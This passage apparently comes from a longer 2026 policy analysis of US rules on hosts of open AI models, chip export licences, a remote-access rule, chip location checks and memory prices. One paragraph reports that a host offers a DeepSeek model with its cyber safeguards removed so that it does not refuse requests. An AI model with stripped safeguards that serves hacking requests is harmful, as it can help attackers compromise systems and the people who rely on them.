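A rule on hosts would be much easier to enforce than a rule on owners, who keep their files on private computers. A host has a business address, a bank account and a public list of the models it offers, so an official could order it to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro and check the next day whether it had. The government could also make hosts check who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a powerful model. A similar rule for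 hosts of open models would affect Maple, which, according to Lee, accepts Bitcoin and which a careful customer can use anonymously.

One of Maple's models would be an obvious early target. Lee notes that the company offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with weights modified to remove all cyber safeguards, and values it for security research because it does not keep refusing requests. An official worried about hacking could ban hosts from offering such versions and leave the standard model alone. A rule requiring hosts to monitor conversations would go much further, because Maple built its service so that it cannot see them.

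A strict rule on hosts would most hurt people who want to use the largest models but cannot buy a server. They might turn to a foreign host, but their data would then leave the country, even though the policy is meant to improve security. Someone with a gaming computer could still run Nemotron 3 Nano at home.

### The chip measures and whom they bind

The US government acted on hardware while Huang was out of office. On 16 November, four days after he resigned, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access. In early December, Congress was close to adding three more chip measures to the annual defence bill.

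| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 | Did the scandal speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for China | Companies that send advanced chips there | In force for years; eased for some chips in January | No |
| Export licences for five more countries | Companies that send advanced chips there, unless the buyer is American | In force since 19 November | Probably |
| Remote-access rule | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Probably |
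| AI Overwatch Act | Companies that sell advanced chips to China | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | Perhaps |
| Chip Security Act (location checks) | Companies that ship advanced chips abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | Perhaps |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | Perhaps |

None of these measures requires someone in the United States to get permission to buy a chip and use it there. Export rules apply when goods leave the country, or when they move or change use abroad. An American who bought an RTX 5090 in Ohio and put it in a computer at home would not be exporting anything.

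### Export licences

The rules on direct sales to China had loosened before the scandal. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau, and told them to judge each application separately. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would partly reverse this by banning sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells for at least 18 months. The Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

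The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because officials saw an unusually high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. American companies that set up data centres in those countries are exempt, but only if the suppliers report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports must be monthly. An American cloud company with servers in Malaysia may therefore face more paperwork, which is probably the closest the rule comes to affecting an American buyer.

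### Remote access by Chinese companies

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule does not entirely abandon that position, but it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

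The bureau set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is enough to run an open model for many customers but far fewer than leading developers use to train one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*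 (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Officials began work on the rule before the Huang scandal. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a small group drafting it in late August, two months before the spying allegation. Officials were finalising the text by about the time Huang resigned, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, which is a fair description of its timing. The scandal probably brought the rule forward and strengthened the Treasury and National Security Council officials who directed it.

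On 23 November, the day Huang returned to Nvidia, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the entity list, including Megaspeed, whose listing it had resisted for months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis published on 2 December, links this decision more closely to the scandal. It is probably the clearest case of the scandal changing a decision about hardware, and it concerned companies suspected of supplying China.

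The November rule also affects open models directly, but in the opposite direction from ZeroHedge's forecast. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally abolished the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. Publishers of open weights gained little in practice, because the classification had never covered published weights. But an existing legal category would have been useful if officials were planning to control published weights, and they removed it a week after Huang resigned.

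### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where advanced chips are after they leave the United States. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, lists three methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, companies could certify where their chips were, or the chips could send signals revealing their location.

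The time a signal takes to reach a chip and return limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may have been busy.

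The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. His claim became more believable on 30 November when, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

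Of these measures, location checks are the most likely to affect American users indirectly. A chipmaker might find it cheaper to build the feature into every chip than to make a separate version for export, so a researcher in Boston could end up with a chip that can report its location. That would be a reasonable privacy concern, but the researcher could still run an open model unless the chip could also be switched off remotely, which a location check does not require. Judging by Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can also impose tracking on foreign customers alone.

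### What the scandal changed in Congress

On 17 July, before anyone had publicly accused Alice Huang of spying, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that there was a plan to add all three bills to the defence bill. The remaining bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. It would mainly affect the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

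The scandal gave the bills' supporters a new argument. On 11 November, the day before Huang resigned, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that senior lawmakers from both parties were citing the allegations about him to press for tighter controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that he gave it shortly before chairing a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang.

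Nvidia's resistance to export controls also seems to have weakened. In 2025 it successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. At the December hearing Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind that measure, reminded Huang of the lobbying and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" A company under investigation over exports has good reason to stop fighting export controls. So the weaker form of ZeroHedge's argument, that a scandal makes restrictions easier to pass, has some support in the case of restrictions on chip sales to China.

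### Proposals to limit private ownership

The Gain AI Act would have helped buyers in the United States by making chipmakers offer them advanced chips before selling those chips to China or other countries of concern. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three current bills, also described their purpose in terms of exports. Faisal quotes her as wanting a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States".

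Limits on private ownership have supporters outside government. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, call for a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose such a low limit because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous AI might need. The H200 went on sale in 2024, so the server in the table above would be at their limit. A person with one graphics card would be well below it, but nearly every company that hosts large open models would be above it.

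Their proposal shows what a hardware crackdown on private users could look like. To enforce a limit on owners, the government would have to track second-hand sales, deal with the chips people already had, and require sellers to record who bought each chip. The November rule and the three bills include none of these measures for purchases within the United States. Congress could add a register later, and location checks would make one easier to maintain, but Congress would need a new justification, because preventing smuggling to China isn't a reason to restrict chips that stay in the country.

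### Shortages and prices

If people lose access to the hardware, the more likely reason is that they can't afford it. Factories that make memory for ordinary computers can also make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, but each gigabyte of it takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. When AI companies pay more, memory makers switch production to serve them. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply bigger customers. Demand has continued. According to a headline on Faisal's site, Amazon was in talks with Samsung and SK Hynix in early December 2026 about memory for its next AI chip.

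Higher memory prices add more to the cost of running a large model at home than a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary memory goes from $4 to $12 a gigabyte. The 15 GB for a small model then costs $180 instead of $60, which few buyers would notice. The 500 GB for a trillion-weight model goes from $2,000 to $6,000, and many enthusiasts would give up. Fewer people could then set up a large model than the year before, even without any official restriction.

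Small inference companies that host open models also struggle to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much computing power, Lambert argued in November. Nvidia also influences who gets chips. Lambert cites a 29 November article in The Information about Nvidia vetting the customer lists of smaller cloud companies. If the purpose is to find hidden Chinese customers, the checks may help prevent smuggling. But they also mean that a start-up's access to chips for hosting open models may depend on Nvidia's opinion of the cloud company it rents from, and a private company's decision about supply is harder to challenge than a published rule.

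The export measures could ease the shortage slightly for Americans, because chips that Chinese companies cannot buy or rent become available to someone else. Stopping smuggling would have little effect. The $7.5 billion in chips that The Information traced to Alice Huang's network over several years equals about six days of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. Closing the remote-access route as well would make more difference. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have twelve times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of six times, if Washington strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licences for H200s. Much of that change would come from China having less computing power, which would also slow the supply of new Chinese open models.
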